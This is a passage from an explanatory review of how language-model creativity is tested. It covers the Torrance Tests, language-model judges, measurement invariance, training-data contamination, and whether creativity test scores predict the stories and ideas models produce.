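Few people could write as well as this comparison group. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes that the study included no casual or mid-level human writers, which may exaggerate the gap between people and AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues had considered adding amateurs to their study, but found them hard to define and expensive to recruit.

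The way the researchers matched the stories for length may also have put the models at a disadvantage. The models' first drafts were too short, so the researchers had them expand the drafts, up to 20 times, until they were within 200 words of the original. Experts later criticised repetitive plots and endings that dragged on. Repeated expansion could easily cause both, although the models may write like that anyway.

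### Four words with different meanings

GPT-4 had reached the 99th percentile for fluency and originality on the published verbal test. Its stories failed most of the questions under the same two headings, but those questions measured different things from the published test.

| Heading | Published Torrance Tests | The 700-question test | Torrance Test of Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Number of relevant ideas | GPT-4's rating of how many ideas there are | Whether, for example, the pace suits the story and the ending feels earned |
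| Flexibility | Number of categories | GPT-4's rating of their variety | Whether, for example, the story takes surprising but fitting turns |
| Originality | Number of ideas missing from a list of common answers | GPT-4's rating of how unusual the ideas are | Whether, for example, the story avoids clichés |
| Elaboration | Amount of added detail, on the drawing test only | GPT-4's rating of the detail | Whether, for example, the characters are complex enough |

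GPT-4's two results for fluency are compatible, since a model can produce many ideas and still pace a story badly. On the published test, a list of 27 consequences can earn 27 points for fluency, however clumsily each one is written. The writer of a story has to choose one consequence and make it convincing, and gets no credit for the other 26.

The standard for originality differs in a similar way. Most ideas that students give on "just suppose" are missing from the publisher's list of common ideas, so an unremarkable idea can earn the point. An expert who reads fiction for a living has a much higher standard for an original story.

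The competition also differs. GPT-4's percentile ranks it against the publisher's adult norm group, and nearly all of those adults would presumably also do badly against Murakami. If a few dozen of them had written stories from the same plots, we could tell how much of GPT-4's poor result came from the harder task and how much from the stronger competition.

### Language models as judges

An expert takes about half an hour to assess one story, at a cost of about $20, so researchers would like language models to do the judging. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried this with the three models that had written the stories. The models' average agreement with the experts was between −.01 and .04, no better than chance.

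Later models have not clearly solved the problem. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories by users of a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and one language model rated the stories from 1 to 5 without being told where they came from.

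| Rating | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Model: human stories | Model: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Among these five, only the difference in elaboration is statistically significant for people. The model gave every AI story a perfect score for creativity, so those scores cannot show which of the five AI writers was best.

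Its ratings of the human stories varied more, but still matched people's ratings poorly. The rank correlation was .31 for elaboration, .23 for creativity and .01 for surprise. People's ratings of creativity correlated most strongly with qualities such as novelty and surprise, whereas the model's did so with elaboration. This casts some doubt on the high elaboration scores in the 700-question test, because a model biased toward detail will rate long, detailed answers highly. But Tutone and colleagues used only one model as a judge, and others may be less biased.

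A different set-up can reverse the preference. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate plots by people and by AI, and the human plots scored higher (2.69 against 2.02). The same method gave accepted and rejected research papers almost the same score (2.84 and 2.85), although the researchers had chosen the papers to differ mainly in the novelty of their ideas. They had labelled all the AI plots uncreative in advance, so a judge could do well on the plots just by recognising machine-written text.

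Lu and colleagues found that a judge gave consistent ratings across three runs on the same text only 40 percent of the time, which is probably too inconsistent for a school scoring the Torrance Tests.

Simpler formulas do no better as general measures. The Creativity Index, for example, measures how much of a text's wording is absent from a large collection of web text. In Lu and colleagues' data, it was higher for human plots than for AI plots (0.72 against 0.53), but barely differed between unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems (0.76 against 0.75). The index can miss an inventive idea written in ordinary words. Among the stories that Tutone and colleagues collected, it correlated with people's ratings of creativity at only .07.

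### CreativityPrism and the newer scores

In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined eight existing tests into one suite and gave it to 17 models. The suite includes the 700-question test, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, the Alternate Uses Task, the Divergent Association Task, two more writing tasks, a coding task and a mathematics task. Each score counts towards quality, novelty or diversity.

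Before using a language model as a judge, the researchers checked it against three human raters per answer. They left out one rater at a time and tested whether the model agreed with the remaining raters at least about as well as that rater did. This is fairer than requiring perfect agreement on a subjective question, but a model can pass more easily when the raters disagree. For the 700-question test, the comparison covered only 42 answers, and the raters were computer scientists.

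They also found that the judges they first tried for that test gave longer answers higher scores and did not penalise repeating one idea in different words. They therefore had the judge summarise each answer and merge similar ideas before scoring it. If 15 ideas were merged into 6, only the 6 counted.

Hou and colleagues dropped the originality score from their version of the 700-question test because the human raters could not agree well enough on it. They also dropped "just suppose" and the story task as too subjective. They still label the test "Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking", although Torrance's instructions encouraged originality most. Torrance's list of common answers is crude, but two scorers who use it will usually give the same answer the same score. Without the list, the raters had to decide for themselves what counted as unusual.

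The remaining parts of the test barely distinguish strong models from weak ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a single computer, both scored .77 for fluency. Across the whole suite, the largest models led the smaller ones by .24 in logical reasoning and .18 in creative writing, but by only .07 in divergent thinking.

Hou and colleagues also published what appear to be the newest scores on the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. They used five of the test's fourteen questions, and each model wrote twelve stories. The table compares three of the stronger models with the results from 2023.

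| Question | *New Yorker*, 2023 | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ending feel earned? | 92% | 19% | 75% | 75% | 92% |
| Are different perspectives convincing? | 72% | 17% | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| Is the story free of clichés? | 92% | 44% | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| Is the form original? | 64% | 8% | 50% | 42% | 58% |
| Would a reader gain an original idea? | 75% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
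| **Average** | **79%** | **22%** | **47%** | **48%** | **50%** |

The newer models seem to have closed about half the gap, mostly through better endings and more original forms. But experts judged the stories in the first two columns, and a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the rest. The researchers instructed it to be "extra harsh" and to answer no most of the time. They had checked it only on AI stories, so nobody knows how it would score the ones from *The New Yorker*. Each story also accounts for 8 percentage points of a result.

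One of the omitted questions was whether a story has a second level of meaning. It was among the two questions on which the 2023 experts agreed most, and it easily met the suite's standard for human agreement, so Hou and colleagues must have left it out because the judge failed its check. GPT-4 had also been furthest behind on this question, so the five-question average may make newer models look closer to professionals than they are. All 17 models date from April 2025 or earlier, and today's best models may write considerably better stories.

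Novelty scores agreed least across the suite. Hou and colleagues explain that novelty has to be measured against something, and that this differs by task, such as known solutions in mathematics or existing text in writing. The coding task rewards programs that use techniques missing from human solutions, so a broken program can get a perfect novelty score. The published Torrance Tests have a milder version of this flaw, because they also reward unusual ideas that would not work.

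### What a test needs to keep

Researchers have dropped some of the Torrance headings or changed their weights. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) leaves out elaboration, and also fluency, because a user can raise or lower fluency by changing the model's settings. *TeamLLM* (2026) keeps all four headings but gives more weight to originality and elaboration, because models produce so many answers that fluency and flexibility barely distinguish them.

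These decisions are sensible for ranking models, but the four headings are a small part of what makes the Torrance Tests distinctive, and many tests of divergent thinking share them. To carry the Torrance name, a test should also keep the open-ended tasks that call for many ideas, the fixed instructions, and originality scores based on how often a described group of people gave the same answer.

Models' scores depend heavily on the instructions. For the Alternate Uses Task, Hou and colleagues followed the first request with remarks such as "Really? Is this the best you can do?" and used the best results. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from .21 to .70. A model's scores after four rounds of such criticism should not be compared with those of people who were asked once.

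The 700-question test keeps some of Torrance's tasks but not his scoring, and the Torrance Test of Creative Writing keeps neither. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that they judge a finished product, while the original is meant to measure a process. Their test may well be better for a publisher choosing stories. But with a name like "expert checklist for short fiction", readers would have been less likely to think that a low score contradicts GPT-4's top-percentile result.

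A new test with its own norm group need not be expensive. Torrance's early lists of common answers came from 500 people. If the same number each spent five minutes on each of 20 new questions, at the £14.59 an hour that Zhao and colleagues paid their raters, the answers would cost about £12,000. Answers to 700 questions would cost about £425,000, so only a shorter test is realistic for most research groups. A language model could match each new answer to the list of common ones, which requires far less judgement than deciding how creative an answer is.

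## Whether a human creativity test can measure creativity in a machine

A new norm group would show how a model's answers compare with people's, but not whether the score means the same thing for both. A school cares about a pupil's score because it hopes the score reflects something about the pupil. It is unclear what, if anything, the same score reflects about a language model.

### The case against human tests

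Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They mostly discuss personality tests, intelligence tests and exams, but their argument would apply to any psychological test. It has four steps:

1. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population. They write items for that population, estimate how answers relate to the trait, and check the result on a sample.
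2. A score has meaning because of relationships found in that population, both between the answers and the trait and between the trait and what people do.
3. Language models do not belong to that population.
4. So a model's score does not show that the model has the trait, unless somebody establishes those relationships again for models.

Sühr and colleagues liken giving a machine a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot was dead. They also point out that nobody would give young children the SAT, an American university entrance exam designed for older adolescents. The second comparison describes a different problem, because young children can reason but need another test.

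The four steps support a weaker conclusion than the robot example suggests. They show that a score is insufficient evidence of a trait, but not that the trait is absent. We know that a robot has no pulse because we know what a pulse is and how robots work, but we have no comparable grounds for saying that a language model has no creative ability. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that we cannot prove that models lack personality.

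The personality test that Sühr and colleagues use as their example in the first step is also better documented than the Torrance Tests. It has a defined target group, English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. The Torrance publisher has not described the 2,718 adults in its verbal norm group, and very few studies have tested adults and then followed them to see what they achieved. We therefore have little evidence of what a score means for a 40-year-old, and even less for a machine.

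### What changes when a model takes the Torrance Tests

Several features of the Torrance Tests work only because the test-taker is a person.

| Feature | Effect on a person's score | What happens with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Favours people who think quickly | Software can write a page in seconds, so a cap on answers replaces the limit |
| Handwriting | Slows people down, some more than others | Research assistants copy out the answers |
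| Fatigue and boredom | Favours people who keep going after the obvious ideas run out | The length of the list depends on the instructions and the model's training |
| Rarity among human answers | Gives points for ideas that few other people had | Can give points for the model's most predictable answer |
| Link to later achievement | Gives schools a reason to use the score | The model has no adulthood to predict |

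The first three features affect fluency. Pupils differ in fluency because they differ in speed, knowledge and persistence, all of which may matter for later creative work. GPT-4 filled nearly the whole answer sheet on the "just suppose" activity, so its fluency score there mostly reflects the number of spaces on the sheet.

An answer that is rare among people can be common for a language model. Suppose a model suggests using an old umbrella as a trellis for beans in 95 of 100 runs, while only one person in 100 thinks of it. The model would get an originality point almost every time for about the most predictable answer it could give. It would get no point for that answer if the list of common answers came from language models instead of people.

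A list of people's common answers shows whether people are likely to find an idea unusual, which matters to someone who wants fresh suggestions. A list of models' common answers would show whether a model had moved away from its usual output. For a human test-taker, one list serves both purposes reasonably well, because the person belongs to the group that supplied the common answers.

The link between scores and later achievement is the hardest feature of the human test to replace when testing a model. Pupils who scored high in Torrance's studies tended to report more achievements decades later, perhaps because they went on having ideas, persisted with them or chose creative jobs. A model does none of this between the test and the next time someone uses it. Researchers would have to compare a model's score with the quality of its other work to give the score a similar meaning.

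### Judging the product

Guzik and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Creativity researchers often distinguish the creative person, process, product and "press" (the surrounding conditions), and Guzik's team chose to assess only the product. They asked whether AI is creative according to other people's evaluation of its output, and concluded that it is. On this view, the test-taker's population doesn't matter. The psychologist Teresa Amabile, quoted in *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026), likewise wrote that judges of creativity "shouldn't need to know where a product came from".

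This is a good reason to judge a model's stories or business plans the same way as a person's. It is a weaker reason to use the Torrance Tests, because nobody wants the products for their own sake. A school asks a pupil for 40 uses for a tin can only to learn something about the pupil. The scorer also barely evaluates each product. Someone who cares about the ideas themselves would do better to have experts rate them, or to try them out.

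Guzik and colleagues also drew on a distinction between psychological creativity (having an idea that is new to oneself) and historical creativity (having one that is new to everybody). They thought the Torrance Tests suited psychological and everyday creativity. But a test-taker may remember a rare answer rather than come up with it, and this is even harder to check with a model that has learned from a large part of the web than with a student.

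A more modest reply to Sühr and colleagues is to compare scores without claiming that they measure a trait. Whether GPT-4 outscored 24 students on a particular task does not depend on what the score measures. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be informative. They also discuss Moritz Hardt's defence of AI benchmarks, which is that shared tests have driven progress by letting researchers rank models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known collections of test images, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same.

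A test can therefore be good at ranking without measuring any trait. Sühr and colleagues answer that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, which people and language models don't share. So GPT-4's lead over the students on one set of tasks might shrink or disappear on another.

Even if the whole argument is right and a score has no established meaning for models, researchers can establish one by checking whether high-scoring models also do well at other creative work. Sühr and colleagues would rather develop new tests for AI, but those need the same checks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire designed for language models and reports that the models' answers still did not match their behaviour.

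### Whether creativity requires a creative process

Mark Runco, who led the 50-year follow-up of Torrance's pupils, rejects the product view. In *The Misleading Definition of Creativity Suggested by AI* (2025), he replies to Guzik and colleagues that the Torrance Tests estimate creative potential, so a high score does not show that AI can be creative. He calls what AI does "artificial creativity" or "pseudo-creativity", because its output resembles creative work but comes from a different process.

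Runco thinks a model lacks several parts of the human creative process: it has no self to express, has no interest of its own in a subject, and does not look for problems. It can generate hypotheses only when asked. He also argues that a model finds new possibilities in existing information, which he would call discovery or innovation.

The usual definition of creativity in psychology requires only originality and effectiveness. In his review of an article on the "hard problems" of AI (2025), Runco adds authenticity, meaning honest self-expression, and intentionality, meaning deliberate choice. In his example, one student hands in a polished assignment written by a chatbot, and another hands in a rougher one based on the student's own ideas. A teacher who looks only at the product would give the first student the better mark. Runco also discusses the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's question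 of whether submarines can swim. He says they can't, partly because nobody could teach a person to swim by describing how a submarine moves.

The examples make a strong case in education, where the aim is to develop the pupil, but they are less convincing when someone only needs the result, such as getting across the sea. Some of Runco's other points would also exclude people who take the Torrance Tests. The examiner sets every problem, so a child's answers are as prompted as a model's. Guilford also described divergent production as a broad search of memory, so drawing on existing knowledge does not distinguish machines from people.

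Runco can answer that the test estimates a child's potential, and that the child will later find problems without an examiner. The model in Guzik's study differs from a child in this respect. Torrance would probably have sympathised with this argument, since his definition of creativity begins with sensing a gap.

Philosophers have made a similar argument about intention. Berys Gaut imagines someone who accidentally knocks over paints that spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful, original picture. Gaut would not call this person creative. *Creativity in AI* (2024) describes his other example, the movement of the earth's crust, which can produce valuable and original diamonds without being creative.

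Pearson and colleagues think that these cases count against the product view, but that requiring conscious intention is too strict. Artists often work without a clear idea of what they are making. Several experts also call AI creative while denying that it has intentions. Pearson and colleagues propose that creativity is an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things repeatedly and not merely at random. The person who spilled the paints presumably could not repeat the result.

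On this account, an intention is only one kind of evidence for the ability. Other kinds include repeated success, the fact that someone designed the system for the purpose, and the system's adapting to obstacles. Pearson and colleagues also say that we would not call a machine creative if it kept producing the same outputs. GPT-4's eight high scores are evidence of repeated success, but they would be much weaker evidence of creative ability if it had given nearly the same rare ideas each time.

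Pearson and colleagues support their account partly by showing that the phrase "creative AI" has become more common in books since about 2017. This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because a writer may use the phrase while denying that AI can be creative. Their account is still useful because it makes the question easier to investigate. Runco and Guzik could agree on every score in the GPT-4 study and still disagree about whether the model was creative, but both could learn something from checking whether the model repeats itself.

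### Comparing people and models statistically

One objection to the third step of the argument against human tests is that language models learned from text that people wrote, so their answers may follow the same patterns as people's answers. Researchers can check this by testing for measurement invariance, as they do with groups of pupils.

Researchers would need scores for each activity from a few hundred people and a comparable number of models, all working under the same limits. They would then check the three levels of invariance in turn. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises against interpreting a difference in average scores until the test has passed all three.

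This method is hard to apply to the Torrance Tests because it needs scores that vary. GPT-4 had the same percentile rank for fluency in all eight runs, and if every model fills the answer sheet, fluency cannot correlate with anything. Letting each model decide when to stop would restore some variation, but that variation might reflect the answer length that developers trained each model to produce.

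Sühr and colleagues had the same problem when they gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality test 100 times. They had to drop 18 items because the answers never varied. One item they kept, on whether the test-taker is "inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is close to creativity. Among 470 people, it had a loading of .60 on open-mindedness, the trait it should measure, so the trait explained about 36 percent (.60²) of the differences in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was .25, so the trait explained only about 6 percent, and the item was almost as strongly related to neuroticism (.24).

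This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure describes differences between 470 people, while the model's figure describes differences between 100 runs of one model. If a single person took the test 100 times, the answers might not follow the usual pattern either. Sühr and colleagues call treating one model as a population "disputable" and list the choice of population among the unsolved problems.

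Testing many different models would be closer to testing many people. A public leaderboard that Sühr and colleagues mention lists about 4,500 models, but many of them are versions of a few original models. A researcher learns less from 50 versions of one model than from 50 unrelated models. If a study has only 49 independent families of models, a correlation of .25 has a 95 percent confidence interval from −.03 to .50. The population of models also changes quickly as developers replace them.

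A researcher could instead tell one model to play many different people, such as a shy accountant or a retired sailor. The answers would vary a lot, but much of the variation would come from the descriptions, so the test would mainly measure how well the model imitates differences between people. Sühr and colleagues report that the personality test failed to show invariance in this set-up as well.

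### Evidence from personality and attitude tests

Nobody appears to have checked the Torrance Tests for measurement invariance between people and language models. The evidence here concerns other constructs, mainly personality and attitudes, so it applies to creativity only by analogy.

The clearest results come from *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), for which Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave personality and risk tests to 56 models. Their method relies on pairs of opposite items. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", but someone who tends to agree with everything will agree with both. Average answers to the two kinds of item will be negatively correlated if people differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if people differ mainly in how readily they agree.

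| Result on the personality test | 20,993 people | 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two kinds of item, across five traits | −.82 to −.69 | .61 to .81 |
| Share of differences due to response bias | 9–16% | 81–90% |

The models' scores therefore mostly reflect a tendency to choose one end of the scale, regardless of the item's content. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item. Commercial models were less biased than the freely available ones, but still more biased than people on most traits. Meyer and colleagues also show that choosing different items can change a model's apparent personality.

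*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gave a personality test to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in scores. Four of the five personality traits correlated at .92 or higher, which made them practically one trait. This suggests that the test fails even the first check for invariance, because the scores do not form the same factors as they do in people.

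Consistent scores do not guarantee validity either. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable when the researchers changed the wording, but they did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks. In some cases, the correlation was negative.

Some researchers think requiring strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, points out that the human survey index it is based on is not invariant across countries. Researchers have barely checked the Torrance Tests for invariance between groups of adults, so it would be inconsistent to reject every comparison with a model while freely comparing 25-year-olds with 65-year-olds. But the failures of invariance on personality tests are severe. For neuroticism, Meyer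 and colleagues found that a correlation of −.82 in people reversed to .68 in models.

How much of this applies to creativity is uncertain. A personality test relies on a model's description of itself, which may be false. The Torrance Tests require ideas, and a model that lists 27 consequences has produced them. It also can't raise its score by agreeing with everything, because the tests contain no statements to agree with.

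But the Torrance Tests have a similar weakness. They have no reverse-scored items, on which giving more answers would lower the score, and because of the fluency confound, a general tendency to write long lists can be mistaken for creative ability. In people, the time limit and tiredness partly restrain this tendency.

### Test items in the training data

Even if a test measured the same thing in people and models, a model might do well because its training data included the test items. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this data contamination in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field. Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) examined 25 studies for *Is Machine Psychology here?* and found that nobody knew how strongly contamination had influenced the results.

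*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes how, even before language models, developers could beat human intelligence tests by solving a type of problem themselves and writing the solution into a program, much as with the 1960s program ANALOGY. Language models can pick up test material without anyone intending it. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) reports that GPT-3 sometimes reproduced text from psychology journals and test manuals.

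Because the publisher protects the Torrance items, a model is less likely to have memorised a particular one. The protection does much less to keep the type of task out of training data. People have been listing unusual uses for paper clips, bricks and tin cans in articles, classrooms and online forums for decades, and researchers keep reusing the same objects. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* took its sixteen objects from research going back to 1960. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) asked for uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants, and printed the exact wording of the test. Training data that includes research papers will probably include that wording.

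If a model's training data contains test answers, its Torrance scores are affected unevenly. A memorised answer earns full marks on a test with right answers, but a model that had memorised the most popular uses for a tin can would score high for fluency and low for originality on the Torrance Tests. Memorising less common uses from craft websites is more likely to inflate the originality score, because rare answers score higher.

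Researchers can test whether a model has memorised test items. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) did this for 37 models used as substitutes for survey respondents. The worst model showed high recall only 4.7 percent of the time, and 22 models showed none. This is reassuring for those questionnaires, but a model that fails to recall an item could still have been trained on hundreds of answers to similar ones.

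A better check for the Torrance Tests would compare a model's originality on familiar and unfamiliar objects. If a model scores much higher with a paper clip than with the plastic collar from a bottle of bleach, and people do not, it is probably drawing on lists of uses in its training data. Researchers could also write new "just suppose" scenarios after a model's training has ended. Neither check would rule out borrowed ideas entirely, but researchers can't rule them out with people either.

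### What one can claim, and the evidence it takes

Much of the disagreement about GPT-4's result comes from treating several different claims as one. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence from the Torrance Tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers earned more points than most people's | Scorers who use the same rules and do not know who wrote what | Guzik and colleagues provide it |
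| GPT-4 is better than people at the task | The same limits for both, and people with a reason to keep going | None, because only the people had a time limit |
| It would do as well on new tasks of this kind | Several new items that cannot have been in its training data | Limited to the published items |
| Its ideas are creative products | Ratings of how new and useful they are, or practical trials | None, because scorers check only relevance and rarity |
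| Models with higher scores do more creative work elsewhere | Scores and independently judged work from many models | None with the publisher's scoring |
| The score reflects the same trait as in people | Invariance, and similar relationships with other measures | None |
| The model creates in the way people do | Evidence about how it produces ideas, and agreement on which processes matter | None, and no test score could provide it |

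Guzik and colleagues' data establish the first claim, but their conclusion that AI is creative in the sense of producing novel output is closer to the fourth. The University of Montana's statement that AI matched "the top 1% of human thinkers" suggests that GPT-4 has the same ability as those people, which is the sixth claim. Sühr and colleagues' objection is strongest against the sixth claim and does not affect the first. Runco is mainly concerned with the last claim, for which a higher percentile would make no difference.

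A company can use a model for brainstorming even if the model's creativity is artificial, or its scores reflect some ability that people don't have, as long as higher scores predict better ideas. However, *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) advises caution about assuming that creativity tests validated on people will work for models.

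## Whether test scores predict what language models create

Torrance waited decades to find out whether his pupils' scores predicted what they would achieve. Researchers can run a similar check on dozens of language models in weeks, by comparing the models' creativity test scores with their stories and research ideas. *Assessing the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) did this with 55 models from ten developers.

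### Four word tests and seven outcomes

None of the tests came from Torrance. Schapiro and colleagues chose four word tests that a computer can score, which kept the cost of testing all 55 models to about $150:

- The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns as different in meaning as possible.
- The conditional DAT adds a cue word, such as "rock", and every noun has to relate to it.
- The Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE) asks for chains of 20 words, each associated with the word before it. A chain scores well if it wanders far in meaning.
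- The Remote Associates Test asks for one word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". It measures convergent thinking.

For the first three tests, a program turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word in a large body of text. Words that people use in similar ways have a similarity near 1, and unrelated words have a similarity near 0. The DAT score is 100 × (1 − the average similarity of all pairs of words), so a score of 80 means an average similarity of .20.

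The researchers then compared the scores with results on seven public benchmarks. The table shows the correlations in the latest version of their paper.

| Outcome | Who or what judges it | Models | DAT | Conditional DAT | PACE | Remote Associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (Chatbot Arena) | Users' votes | 54 | .49 | .00 | .71 | .62 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | A language model | 35 | .76 | .04 | .71 | .44 |
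| Stories with required elements (Mazur) | Several language models | 21 | .61 | .29 | .76 | .51 |
| Variety of repeated answers (Hivemind) | Computed distance | 25 | .30 | .25 | −.05 | −.24 |
| Variety of good answers (NoveltyBench) | Automatic scoring | 27 | .06 | .25 | .10 | −.02 |
| Connecting ideas (Kombine) | Benchmark score | 20 | .69 | −.06 | .70 | .58 |
| Scientific ideas (LiveIdeaBench) | Several language models | 28 | .23 | .05 | .39 to .44 | .23 |

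Only the correlations of about .4 or more are statistically significant. The last row gives a range for PACE because its correlation depends on which of three sets of word data the researchers used.

Three of the tests predicted writing, some strongly, but no test predicted every outcome, and none predicted how varied a model's answers were. With 27 models, though, an observed correlation of .25 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −.14 to .58, so a test could be moderately related to variety without the data showing it.

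Most of these outcomes are scores on other automated tests. People judged only the Chatbot Arena writing, by voting for the better of two answers. The DAT predicted their votes less well than it predicted scores on the two benchmarks judged by language models. Since model judges often disagree with people about fiction, the .49 for Arena votes may be a better guide than the .76 from model judges to how well the DAT predicts writing that people like.

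### Creativity or general ability

A more capable model will tend to score higher on a creativity test and write better stories. To control for this, Schapiro and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, an exam of knowledge and reasoning. They predicted each writing score from the exam results, then correlated the creativity tests with the variation in writing scores that the exam didn't explain.

| Writing benchmark | DAT | PACE | Remote Associates |
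|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | .39 | .41 | .15 |
| EQ-Bench | .53 | .30 | .08 |
| Mazur | .68 | .52 | .28 |

The DAT's three correlations are all significant, which is why Schapiro and colleagues call it the best predictor of creative writing. PACE has two significant correlations and the Remote Associates Test has none. PACE is slightly better for just guessing which model writes best, because its unadjusted correlations with writing average .73, compared with .62 for the DAT. But the DAT adds more to what an exam already shows. No test had a significant correlation with connecting ideas or with scientific ideas after the adjustment.

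The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reached different conclusions. It covered 54 models and six outcomes, and adjusted for users' overall votes on Chatbot Arena as well as the exam. After that adjustment, PACE's correlations with writing fell to between .11 and .21, and the researchers described PACE as mostly a measure of general ability.

Adjusting for overall votes removes most of the variation in the creative writing votes, because the same users' votes in the two categories correlate at .98. Even a test that predicted the writing votes perfectly could correlate at most √(1 − .98²), or .20, with what remained. Users may also prefer a model overall partly because it writes with imagination. In that case the adjustment removes some of the creativity along with the general ability, much as adjusting a Torrance originality score for fluency may remove some of the originality.

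The May version also named the conditional DAT the best predictor of divergent thinking because it correlated at .63 with NoveltyBench. That correlation came from too few models to be significant, and it fell to .25 with 27 models. The researchers had also proposed their own test, which asks for ten very different nouns that each connect to a set of given words, and reported a correlation of .57 with scientific ideas. The latest version does not list that test among its main findings. These results changed so much within one year, mostly because of a few more models and a different adjustment, that they are not yet a safe basis for choosing a test.

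Although the DAT has had success with writing, a simple program that cannot write a sentence can outscore both language models and people. Schapiro and colleagues wrote one that picks a random noun and then keeps adding the noun furthest in meaning from those it already has. It averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the language models and 78.4 for people. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026), which introduced the conditional version, raises the same doubt by comparing models with one program that picks words at random and another designed to score high. A DAT score may therefore be informative about a language model but meaningless for another kind of software.

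### Torrance-style tasks and advertising

The closest thing to a study of this kind with Torrance-style tasks comes from advertising. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann's *Creativity Benchmark* asked 678 people, nearly all of them in marketing or related fields, to compare ideas from 16 models for 100 brands. They saw two anonymous ideas at a time and picked the better one, making 11,012 comparisons in all.

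The researchers turned these choices into a strength score for each model. If two models' scores differ by d, the stronger one should win 1/(1 + e^−d) of their contests. The best model scored only 0.45 above the worst, so it would win about 61 percent of their contests.

The same models also did four kinds of task with new questions, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube or explaining how cities would change if rain fell upwards. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how closely the ranking of the models on each rating matched the practitioners' ranking.

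| Task | Flexibility | Originality | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New uses and improvements | – | .33 | – |
| Consequences of strange events | −.08 | .13 | .00 |
| Short stories | – | .20 | −.10 |
| Practical problems | – | .32 | – |

Nearly every model got a 5 for fluency and flexibility on the first task, so those two ratings could not predict anything. OpenAI's o3 had the highest originality rating on three of the four tasks, but the practitioners ranked it near the middle.

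None of these correlations is significant, but 16 models are too few to rule out a useful correlation. The 95 percent confidence interval around .33 runs from about −.20 to .71. The correlations might also have been higher if people, rather than GPT-4o, had rated the Torrance-style answers. When Bhat and colleagues had three language models judge the advertising ideas, the resulting rankings correlated with the practitioners' at .04 to .63.

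The results fit John Baer's view that creativity is specific to a field. Each advertising idea had to suit a particular brand and use fewer than 50 words, but listing many uses for an inner tube involves neither requirement. An agency choosing a model would learn more from asking its own staff to compare a few dozen ideas than from test scores.

### The average person and the best people

Many researchers have compared models' scores with people's without testing whether the scores predict what models create. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, gave GPT-4 and 151 people the Alternate Uses Task, a consequences task and the DAT. GPT-4 gave more original and more elaborate answers, even after the researchers controlled for the number of ideas. In other studies people scored higher, and *Are Semantic Networks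 Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) lists results of both kinds.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the University of Toronto's announcement, is the largest comparison. It compared the DAT scores of 100,000 people with those of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models scored higher than the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people, and they fell even further short of the top tenth's average. People's film synopses and haikus also covered a wider range of meanings than GPT-4's, although the people who wrote them were probably more practised writers than those who took the DAT.

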